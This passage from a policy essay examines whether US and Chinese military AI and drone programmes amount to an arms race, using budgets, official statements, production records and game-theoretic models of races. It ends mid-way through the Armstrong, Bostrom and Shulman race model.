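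The interview could reassure an American viewer that the government had made a deal and stayed vigilant. A Chinese official would have noticed that the deal changed neither the American lead nor the restrictions that protect it.

The administration's new name for AI, "superintelligence", adds to the confusion. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that Hegseth, speaking at Quantico, credited "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" with the spread of cheap, precise strikes. He spoke the day after Trump's renaming order and almost certainly meant the ordinary AI that already helps to guide weapons. But a translator in Beijing who had missed the order could report that the American defence secretary thought superintelligence had arrived.

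### Defence and "world-class" forces

Chinese leaders write about defence, modernisation and the need to keep up with changes in warfare, and do not describe dominance as their goal. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as "on the horizon". In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in October 2025, repeated that goal and also called for ways to counter such forces. Hegseth similarly wants both drones and defences against them.

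Xi's larger goals, as Qi recounts, are for the PLA to complete its basic modernisation by 2035 and become a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. Beijing has never published a definition of "world-class". It could mean as good as America's forces or better than them, and American planners have to allow for the stronger meaning.

Internationally, China presents itself as an opponent of the race. In a 2021 position paper, it urged governments, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. Chinese officials have since said many times that they do not want an AI arms race, and they want the United Nations to lead in writing the rules.

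This position makes sense for a country that is behind. The United States has the larger military budget and the best AI models, and Chinese media report that American forces used AI extensively in their attacks on Venezuela and Iran. A weaker country can build up its forces without hoping to dominate, and it would benefit from rules that restrain the leader. An American sceptic would answer that a country gives up little by opposing dominance it can't yet achieve, and that China's sincerity could be properly tested only if it took the lead.

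Chinese statements are also hard to check against Chinese programmes. Hegseth's memorandum lists projects and deadlines that a foreign analyst can follow. In Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026), experts said the true extent of China's military AI remained unclear, although the PLA has publicly displayed autonomous drones and "robot dogs". Americans therefore have fewer facts with which to confirm China's claim that it wants only to defend itself, and secrecy makes the worst case easier to believe.

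### How Beijing answers American moves

Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, gave the ministry's clearest objection in March 2026. The background was a dispute between the Pentagon and its suppliers. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, so that companies could not forbid lawful military uses. Reports then appeared that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted access to American companies' AI.

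According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, Jiang responded that China opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance". He warned against giving algorithms power over life and death, and said that the future shown in *The Terminator*, an American film about machines that turn on humanity, could come true. He wanted all AI weapons kept under human control.

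The Pentagon and its suppliers were arguing about whether the government or a software company should decide how the armed forces use a product they have bought. Jiang treated the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" as a step towards machines that choose whom to kill. He had a point, because a company's refusal can limit how an army uses AI. But the demand does not by itself remove a human from any decision, and Directive 3000.09 was still Pentagon policy. Jiang also had reasons to choose the darkest interpretation, since he was contrasting China with an America at war and ended by calling for rules under the United Nations.

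Chinese media reported the Autonomous Warfare Command much more quietly. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) described the command's purpose and the Pentagon's request for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal* for both. The state broadcaster CCTV and the state-run China News Service carried similar reports. None of the three included a comment from a Chinese official. The lack of comment is weak evidence that Beijing was unconcerned, because the news reached China on 1 October, its National Day, when government offices close for a long holiday. Jiang's complaint about dominance came six months before the announcement, but it shows what the ministry would probably object to in the command.

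Chinese officials use a different tone when Americans criticise them. In July the United States complained about a Chinese missile test. Xinhua's *U.S. finger-pointing at China's normal missile launch typical of hegemonism* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the launch routine and said it was not directed at any country. She pointed out that China had notified the United States in advance and that America tests missiles from its own submarines every year. She accused Washington of "double standards and hegemonism", the latter being the Party's long-standing term for a great power imposing its will on others. Both governments, then, regard their own tests and purchases as routine and the other's as a sign of ambition, as Butterfield would have expected.

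### One sentence in two capitals

At Quantico Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich will help to direct. He said America needed to achieve "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come".

Few people in the hall would have taken that as a message to China, because Hegseth was promising young soldiers that they would have better weapons than any enemy. WBOI's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military* (2026) describes a partisan speech in which he attacked the press and blamed earlier generals and defence secretaries for weakening the armed forces. Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that in the same speech he urged Congress to pass $350 billion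 in new defence spending. He would find it hard to win that vote if he told Congress that America's forces were already good enough. Allies in Asia, whom the Pentagon is pressing to spend more on their own defence, could take the promise of better weapons as a sign that America would not abandon them.

An analyst in Beijing explaining the sentence to the PLA's leaders would probably begin with "for decades to come". That period includes 2035, and possibly the middle of the century, the two dates by which Xi wants the PLA to have caught up. If Hegseth succeeds, the PLA could meet every target on time and still be the weaker force. The analyst would also have to choose between this statement and the Pentagon's denial in January that it wanted to dominate China.

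A generous analyst would read "dominance on the battlefield" as winning a war if one starts, and the January strategy as a description of what America wants in peacetime. A suspicious one would think that the Pentagon wrote the strategy partly for foreign readers and that Hegseth was franker with his own troops. Intelligence services usually trust what officials tell their own side over what they tell foreigners, but that rule could mislead here, because politicians exaggerate to friendly audiences and Hegseth knew he was being filmed.

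American actions don't settle whether Hegseth means what he says. His memorandum, the budget request and the wars in which American forces have used AI all suggest that he does. But the drone command did not yet exist, and Congress had not agreed to create it. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* also reports that the US Army had recently ordered a drone warfare unit in Europe to return to ordinary infantry duty. An army determined to dominate through drones would be unlikely to do that, unless one office did not know what another was doing.

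Because the evidence is divided, the analyst may decide by comparing the consequences of each mistake. Taking Hegseth too seriously would waste some Chinese money on drones, but dismissing the sentence if he meant it could leave the PLA facing a stronger enemy in a war over Taiwan. The safer advice is to assume that he meant it and to speed up China's own unmanned forces. Qi describes a general pattern in which each side often sees the other's new deployments as pressure and responds with equal or greater effort, so that both could "win the race but lose security". But Qi doubts that fear explains everything, because each country also hopes to use the new technology to change the balance in its favour.

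An American analyst reading Chinese statements has the same problem. A Chinese promise to speed up unmanned forces, together with the goal of a world-class military, would look like preparation for a war over Taiwan, and China's statements against an arms race would look like propaganda. The Pentagon already judges China mainly by its forces, and it wrote in January that the speed and scale of the build-up "speak for themselves". Hegseth used that build-up in October to defend his command, and the analyst in Beijing will in turn treat his defence as evidence.

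Hegseth's supporters would say that this account makes too much of a speech. On the deterrence model, a rival tempted to attack should hear plainly that it would lose, and modest language might encourage it to try. They can also point out that Xi set the goals for 2035 and the middle of the century in 2017, nine years before Quantico, and that China was building up its forces long before that. A softer speech would not have made him give up those goals. But Chinese officials who want to reach them sooner can now quote the speech to support their case.

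## Do weapons and budgets show an arms race?

As of December 2026, there is clearer evidence of mutual reaction than of an abnormal build-up. The Pentagon has asked for an enormous increase in spending on drones and AI, but Congress has not agreed to fund most of it. China's official defence budget has grown steadily, and nobody outside China knows how much of it goes on AI. American and Chinese planners have plainly studied each other's programmes and adjusted their own. Both have also studied the war in Ukraine, which would have led them to buy drones even if they were not rivals.

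### In service, in testing or on parade

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **AI for intelligence and targeting** | In use | Bought; extent of use unclear |
| **Drones that fly with fighter jets** | In testing and early production | Displayed; number in service unclear |
| **Drone swarms** | Tested in limited conditions | Demonstrated; in development |
| **Ground robots** | Remote-controlled models in use; armed robot dogs tested | Robot dogs displayed and taken on exercises |
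| **Humanoid robots** | No established military use | No established military use |

Project Maven, the American system for sorting drone footage, is the best-documented case of military AI in regular use. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan helped to create it in 2017 because the armed forces were collecting more video, satellite images and intercepted signals than people could review. He calls this "a problem we could not solve without AI" in *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted by The Indian Express. The armed forces would have had the same problem without a Chinese rival. Google worked on Maven until its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over in 2019. In December 2025 the Pentagon also opened GenAI.mil, which gives its three million staff access to commercial chatbots, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology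 investment* (Bego, 2026).

The PLA buys AI for intelligence work too, but outsiders know much less about how its units use it. Two American officials told the *New York Times* that China was experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own, but they did not say how far the experiments had got.

Drones that fly with fighter jets are the weapons each side watches most closely. The US Air Force's version, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are pilotless jets that carry extra missiles or sensors alongside a crewed fighter. The Air Force wants 100 to 150 at first and eventually 1,000. In July 2026 Anduril's Fury, one of these aircraft, fired an inert missile at a simulated target, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). Air Force officials insist that a human operator decides whether to use weapons. By September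 the Fury had flown beside F-35 fighters, but Anduril was still working towards demonstrating true teamwork between the two, according to Newdick (2026) in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*. China has paraded several aircraft of this kind, but parades don't show how many squadrons have them or whether their software works.

In a swarm, drones coordinate with one another instead of each following its own pilot. A Chinese supplier flew 67 drones together at a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, where an animated film showed them destroying a missile launcher. American officials say China is now developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate an attack without human input. American forces have tried swarms only in limited scenarios, and Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* notes that coordinating large numbers of drones remains difficult where an enemy can disrupt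 communications.

The war in Ukraine has not shown whether drone swarms work. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that people steer most of the drones there by remote control and that the drones do not really cooperate. Bego also warns against overstating their autonomy, since AI mostly helps pilots lock on to targets and get past jamming.

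American troops used thousands of remote-controlled ground robots to dispose of bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, long before the current AI boom. US Marines have since tested robot dogs that carry guns. Chinese soldiers took a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, and four-legged "robot wolves" appeared in the 2025 Beijing parade.

### Who can build more robots

*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hegseth predicted the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones that year and millions in later years. Millions of drones would require millions of batteries, cameras and small electric motors, which China is better equipped to make than any other country.

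The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small civilian drones. China also produces about 90% of the strong rare-earth magnets used in electric motors.

Americans worry about this for two reasons. The first is that their own industry is weak at the cheap end of the market. The senator who opened a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March described American drone makers and the Pentagon as "years behind the curve" on drones weighing less than 20 pounds. The second is that American manufacturers depend on Chinese parts, which gives Beijing leverage. When China began to license exports of some magnets in April 2025, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that Beijing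 wanted an assurance that the magnets for the company's humanoid robots would not be put to military use. That September, the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security.

The Pentagon's budget request reflects the same worry. It is asking for $53.6 billion for its main drone programme and nearly as much, $48.8 billion, to deal with shortages of critical minerals and build up domestic supplies, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The size of the minerals request suggests that the Pentagon does not see software as its main problem.

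Anduril has tried to make its Fury combat drone easy to build. The company chose aluminium over titanium, borrowed methods from makers of recreational boats, and picked a business-jet engine because suppliers for it already existed, Stone (2026) reports in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*. Its Ohio plant could build about 150 Furies a year. But when the plant finished its first Fury, it had about 140 of the 4,008 workers Anduril has promised, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026).

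Chinese companies also ship most of the world's humanoid robots. In 2025 members of Congress asked the administration to investigate Unitree, one of the largest makers, over possible links to the PLA. Unitree, Boston Dynamics and other firms had promised in 2022 not to put weapons on general-purpose robots. For now, humanoids are an expensive way to carry explosives, since a small drone could deliver them for a few hundred dollars. The factories are a more serious concern than the robots, because a company that can mass-produce joints and motors for humanoids could make parts for other machines during a war.

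Very little of this manufacturing is a Chinese response to the United States. Most of the industrial robots weld cars or assemble electronics, and China would want them anyway as its workforce shrinks. American planners still have reason to care, because in a long war the side that can replace its drones faster has a great advantage. But Beijing can see their response as hostility toward China's civilian industry.

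### A parade in Beijing and a factory in Ohio

In September 2025 Xi Jinping stood with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un as Chinese forces paraded several models of drone designed to fly into battle alongside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials later told the *New York Times* that the Pentagon had concluded its own programme was lagging behind China's. Officials pushed defence companies to do more. In March 2026 Anduril began building the Fury, which looks similar to the Chinese drones, at a new plant outside Columbus, Ohio. In April Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian reported in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that production had started three months early, which one defence official called part of an effort to close the gap with China.

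Production in Ohio would have begun even without the parade, though the gap of only six months makes it look like a reaction. Anduril announced the plant in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and planned to start manufacturing there in July 2026. It was already building the aircraft in small numbers in California, according to FlightGlobal's *Anduril begins production of YFQ-44A autonomous fighter at new Ohio factory*. The Fury first flew in October 2025, too soon after the parade for anyone to have designed it in response. At most, the parade can explain why production in Ohio started earlier than planned.

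Anduril had other reasons to hurry. The Air Force was testing the Fury against a rival from General Atomics and had said it might choose a winner that summer, with orders for at least 100 aircraft. A working production line would have helped Anduril's case. The Air Force gave contracts to both companies, and *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that General Atomics has begun building its aircraft too. Ohio had also offered Anduril $310 million in grants and a tax credit that could be worth more than $450 million, in return for investment and jobs. Stone attributes the American military's growing interest in uncrewed aircraft to their success in Ukraine and Iran and does not mention the parade.

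The only source for the explicit link to China is one unnamed official, who may have been right. Officials could have pressured the company after the parade, and the company could have willingly agreed. The first Fury built in Ohio came off the production line on 27 July, the month work was originally due to begin.

The evidence of reaction is better over a longer period. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who launched the programme, used to list his three priorities as "China, China and China". The rivalry shaped the decision to have such an aircraft at all, long before the parade. Chinese designers had also been watching American ones. The American company Kratos flew a drone wingman called the Valkyrie in 2019, and two years later a Chinese manufacturer exhibited a very similar aircraft at Zhuhai. An analyst who starts in September 2025 will conclude that America was responding to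 China, but could conclude the reverse by starting in 2019.

### The Third Offset

Chinese officers were similarly alarmed a decade earlier. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then the American defence secretary, announced a search for technology to restore a military lead he thought was eroding, an effort that became known as the Third Offset. An offset uses better technology to counter an enemy's strengths, especially its numbers. The first relied on nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet army in the 1950s, and the second on stealth aircraft and precision weapons from the 1970s. Robert Work, Hagel's deputy, thought the third would come from autonomous systems and from teams of people and machines.

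PLA officers and researchers studied the programme closely. Elsa Kania, an American scholar who analysed their writings in 2017, found that they worried about falling a generation behind and that Chinese research often tracked American initiatives. That October, Xi told the Party congress to speed up the development of military intelligentisation. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of using innovation to pursue "absolute military superiority".

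This case is stronger than the one in Ohio because Chinese military writers discussed the American programme in publications meant for their own colleagues, not to impress a foreign audience or win a factory contract. Even so, the Third Offset was not the only cause. Another was AlphaGo, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go, not to threaten China. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Kania found that the match made a deep impression on the PLA, whose strategists took it as evidence that a machine could outthink a human commander.

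Hagel was himself responding partly to Chinese missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft away from China's coast. China had invested in those missiles after watching American forces defeat Iraq in 1991 and after the United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan in 1996. China kept the plans it had made in response to the "Third Offset" even after the Trump administration dropped that label in 2017.

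### The sceptics' one per cent

Scharre accepts that the two militaries are competing but thinks it is "clearly not an arms race". An arms race requires an abnormal build-up, and Scharre sees none in AI spending. The Pentagon could not total its own spending on AI, but Bloomberg's reporters once went through its budget and arrived at about 1%. "That's not even a priority," Scharre told Rodriguez. On that evidence, the F-35 fighter was the real priority, whatever senior officials said about AI.

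Scharre prefers to call the US-China military AI rivalry an "adoption competition". American and Chinese forces will have access to roughly the same AI, because the two countries' leading laboratories are perhaps six to twelve months apart. Scharre estimates that the American military is at least five years behind the laboratories in using AI, so a one-year lead at the frontier is worth very little to it. The advantage goes to the force that reorganises better around the new tools, as happened with tanks and aircraft, and Scharre does not think anyone knows which force that will be. Bego similarly describes China's goal as being the most effective at deploying AI in its military.

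Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, objects to the phrase "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology. "We don't talk about an electricity arms race," he told the *New York Times*.

The 1% figure leaves out most of the cost of developing the commercial AI models that the Pentagon pays to use, and neither man's argument corrects for this. Private companies and their investors pay most of that cost, whereas a battleship before the First World War appeared in a naval budget at its full price. Bego reports that large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. Almost none of that is defence spending, yet some of it produced the models on GenAI.mil. A military could therefore become much more capable through AI while its AI budget stayed small.

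### What the $74 billion would buy

Six months after Scharre's interview, the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Jay Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said the request would triple spending in this area, according to the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. Most of the money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. This appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

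That sum is about 5% of the Pentagon's whole request, but it doesn't refute Scharre, because it counts different things. The 1% is an estimate of past spending on AI. The $74 billion is a request for machines, whether or not they use AI. It covers drones that a person flies by remote control, and the means of shooting other people's drones down. Oliverio's breakdown of the $53.6 billion at its centre shows how little is for AI as such:

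| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Stopping enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Getting supplies through under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and systems that let drones work together | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

The period also differs. According to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, the group would have up to five years to spend its money. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is less than $11 billion a year.

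A fairer comparison with Scharre's figure is the $58.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. This is 4% of the total request, four times Bloomberg's estimate. But $46 billion of it is a multi-year investment in government-owned supercomputers, which the Pentagon calls its "AI Arsenal" and says it needs "to win the AI arms race". The remaining $12.5 billion is about 1.1% of the ordinary defence budget, almost exactly the same as Scharre's figure.

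The Pentagon planned to pay for the supercomputers and the $53.6 billion in drone spending through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority. Hegseth's appeal in October for about $50 billion was probably for the same drone spending, although Oliverio treats it as separate. By late August, Republican leaders in Congress were considering $60 billion for defence through reconciliation instead of the $350 billion requested, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that reconciliation was no longer an option for next year and said the administration would look for "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

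Congress may still pay for part of it. A Senate committee's bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and may fund other drones under other headings. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that officials could ask for $10 billion this year and "not really change their plan at all". The armed forces are likely to run on stopgap funding until March, and until then they can't start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress makes an exception. Support in Congress for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command also looks uncertain.

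How hard the Pentagon fights for the money will test Scharre's description, "not even a priority", better than the request did. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that without reconciliation it might sacrifice some costly traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones. The same budget request would raise F-35 purchases from 47 to 85 in a single year. If Congress forces a choice and the Pentagon gives up F-35s to buy autonomous weapons, Scharre's description will be out of date.

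Congress has approved a 17% rise in the Pentagon's total budget, from $862 billion in 2025 to $1,009 billion in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its own proposal for 2027 as the largest ever annual investment of its kind after inflation, but also as only 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average. The share of the economy measures the burden on Americans, but the rate of growth is a better test of an arms race because Chinese planners have to respond to the ships and aircraft the money buys. By that test the build-up is abnormal, though it pays for missiles, ships and barracks as well as drones, and the war with Iran is part of the reason for it.

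### What China spends

China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% each year from 2023 to 2025. That is fast but usual for China, so the official figures show no abnormal build-up. They are also incomplete, and outside estimates of Chinese military spending run well above the published total. Converting yuan into dollars also understates what China gets for its money, because soldiers and factory workers cost less there.

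Estimates of military AI spending are weaker still. The Georgetown figure of more than $1.6 billion a year comes from 343 AI contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It is less than 1% of China's official defence budget for that year, so Scharre's argument would apply to China as well. But the researchers could count only contracts that the PLA made public, and those contracts are now six years old. The figure leaves out secret programmes and much of the private research that Beijing encourages through subsidies and "civil-military fusion", its policy of drawing commercial companies into defence work. Frenkel and colleagues cite researchers who think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States. So little of either budget is public that the actual gap could be large in either direction.

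Chinese officers are often pessimistic about their own forces. For years military newspapers have criticised the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's centre, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI and found complaints about poor data, inadequate testing, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders might not trust. Some writers thought the United States was ahead.

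These complaints deserve some weight because officers made them to one another, in Chinese. But an officer who wants a bigger budget has reason to describe a weakness, and so does an American senator who says his country's drone industry is years behind. Each military may sincerely believe that it is behind the other.

### Counting a rival's software

Before 1914, a British planner could count German battleships in the dockyard and compare the size of their guns. Drones are harder to count, but an analyst can still use satellite photographs of the Ohio plant to estimate how many aircraft it might produce in a year. The photographs don't show the aircraft's software, which determines whether 100 of them fight as a group or get in one another's way.

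Scharre suggests that the difficulty of comparing military AI could make war more likely. A government that can see its rival has three times as many aircraft may decide not to fight. If the difference is in the quality of their swarming programs, both governments can believe they are ahead, and there is no obvious way to find out short of a battle. Comparing budgets doesn't help much, since a cheap program may be better than an expensive one and a military can license a model that a private company paid to train.

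Scharre also gives arguments on the other side, such as that AI makes it easier to sift satellite images, so armies may find it harder to gather for a surprise attack. American intelligence saw Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine and shared the evidence with European allies. But it mostly saw troops and vehicles, and a swarm's software doesn't have to be gathered in one place before an attack. The *New York Times* reports that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals, and try to infer what they can't observe.

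## How does belief about a rival change what a state does?

A government that can't see its rival's software has to guess when deciding how hard to push its own. A simple game shows how much that guess matters. Two states each choose to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the state and the second is its value to the rival.

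| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state does best if both hold back, because they save money and avoid the dangers of haste. Racing alone gives a state a lead, but the cost and risk make this slightly worse than joint restraint. The worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its rival races.

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be greater than 2/3. A government that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of holding back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both hold back.

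Now suppose that being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 8p − 4, and p has to exceed 6/7, or about 86%, for that to be the better choice. The state has become more afraid of losing, though the rival has done nothing new. This could happen if the state came to believe that the leader in AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

If the lone racer's payoff in the original table rises from 3 to 5, a state's belief about its rival no longer affects its best choice. Racing is worth 2 + 3p and restraint is worth 4p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back, so racing is better for any p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. Trust can't prevent this in a single round, because even a state that was sure its rival would hold back would get more by racing.

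In the original game, two states that both prefer restraint can still race because of what each believes about the other's beliefs. Suppose Washington is 90% sure that Beijing prefers restraint, but Beijing sees a 40% chance that Washington is determined to race. Beijing's p is then only 60%, which is too low for restraint, so it races. If Washington works this out, it races too.

### Which game do the two governments think they are in?

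People who favour racing often argue that if America doesn't build advanced AI, China will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, says this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes that it is one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so p depends partly on what the state itself does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. It argues that, on these assumptions, a race threatens war and loss of control over the AI, so both states should prefer joint restraint. It calls this a trust dilemma, which is the game in the table above.

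Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a choice between being careful and cutting corners. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one cuts corners, the careful one finishes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either cuts corners, both lose c because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. If c is 1, both countries will cut corners whatever they believe about each other. If c is 3, it is also stable for both to be careful, provided each expects the other to be.

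American officials mostly talk as if they were in the prisoner's dilemma. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" implies a huge difference between A and B. Hegseth nearly stated the inequality when he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, though he was referring to military systems, not AGI.

Chinese officials describe something closer to the trust dilemma. They say they don't want an arms race, and the warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion implies a high c. Yet the foreign ministry dismissed September's calls for a slowdown as a way to hold back a competitor. A government might well say that if it wanted joint restraint but thought p was low, or if it meant to race all along.

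We can't tell from a state's conduct alone which game it is in, because a mistrustful state in the first game behaves exactly like a state in the prisoner's dilemma. They would behave differently only if p rose, for example through an agreement that each side could check. The mistrustful state would then stop, while the state in the prisoner's dilemma would cheat if it could.

The two governments' incentives may also vary by technology. Neither gains much from being the only one to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so restraint there should be fairly easy. It is much more tempting to build software that finds targets faster when the other side doesn't have it.

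### Behind, level or ahead

The probability p is about what a rival will choose. A government also has some view of how far the rival has got.

An American official who thinks China is far behind has time to test systems properly, since America would still lead after a few months' delay. But the same official has little reason to negotiate, because an agreement would require America to give up an advantage that China can't take away. Bessent thinks China is far behind in chips and supports tighter limits on them.

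Belief in parallel tracks is each side's assumption that the other is pursuing the same capability at about the same pace. It gives each side the most reason to work hard and the least room for caution, because a month of testing could decide who finishes first. It is also hard to disprove, since a Chinese display of a capability seems to confirm it and an analyst can attribute the lack of one to secrecy. The belief has decent support for frontier models, where the best Chinese ones are perhaps half a year behind, but much less for military software, which outsiders can't measure.

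A state that thinks its rival is ahead is the hardest to predict. It may give up, take an unsafe shortcut or hurry to catch up, as Pentagon officials did when they concluded that China's combat drones were more advanced. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races for risky technologies, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard also has good reason to want talks, which makes the leader suspicious of its offers to negotiate.

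*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for coming first is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. A rival a few months behind may prefer to race, so a pact may be hard to reach if the United States and China are that close in frontier AI.

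### How a response to an imagined programme creates a real one

Mirror-imaging is intelligence analysts' term for assuming that a foreign government wants what one's own would want in its place. An American who is convinced that the first country to reach AGI wins everything may find it hard to believe that China's leaders care more about getting AI into factories, and may suspect that the factory work is cover for a secret AGI project. Mirror-imaging can also lead analysts to miss a real programme, such as a Chinese attempt to reach AGI through robots.

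An American who expected China to pursue weapons similar to those of the United States would often have been right, because PLA researchers followed American programmes closely after the Third Offset.

Worst-case planning is more deliberate. Military planners are supposed to prepare for what an enemy might be able to do, since underestimating it could mean defeat. But the habit lowers p, the probability they assign to a rival's restraint. Suppose analysts put p somewhere between 60% and 90%, with 75% as their best estimate. In the original game, a government that uses the best estimate holds back, while one that plans on the lowest figure races. If the payoff for being left behind is −4, a government races even on the best estimate.

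A false report can do permanent damage. Suppose one lowers Washington's p from 70% to 60%, and Washington starts to race. Beijing responds with its own programme, which American analysts take as proof that the report was true. They can discover the error only by establishing which programme began first.

In the late 1950s, the United States feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. Instead, the US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when Americans learned that the estimate was wrong, they had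 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so Soviet planners faced a large force that had been started because of a false estimate.

Fear of a German atomic bomb had helped start the Manhattan Project in the same way. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Germany did have a programme, but the Americans had exaggerated the threat.

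In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that believes a rival could gain a war-winning weapon might act to stop it, even if the weapon could never work.

### Would it help if each side could see the other?

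The best-known formal model of an AI race gives reason to doubt that openness would prevent races caused by false beliefs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

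Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as disaster. A large μ means skill counts for more than cutting corners.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

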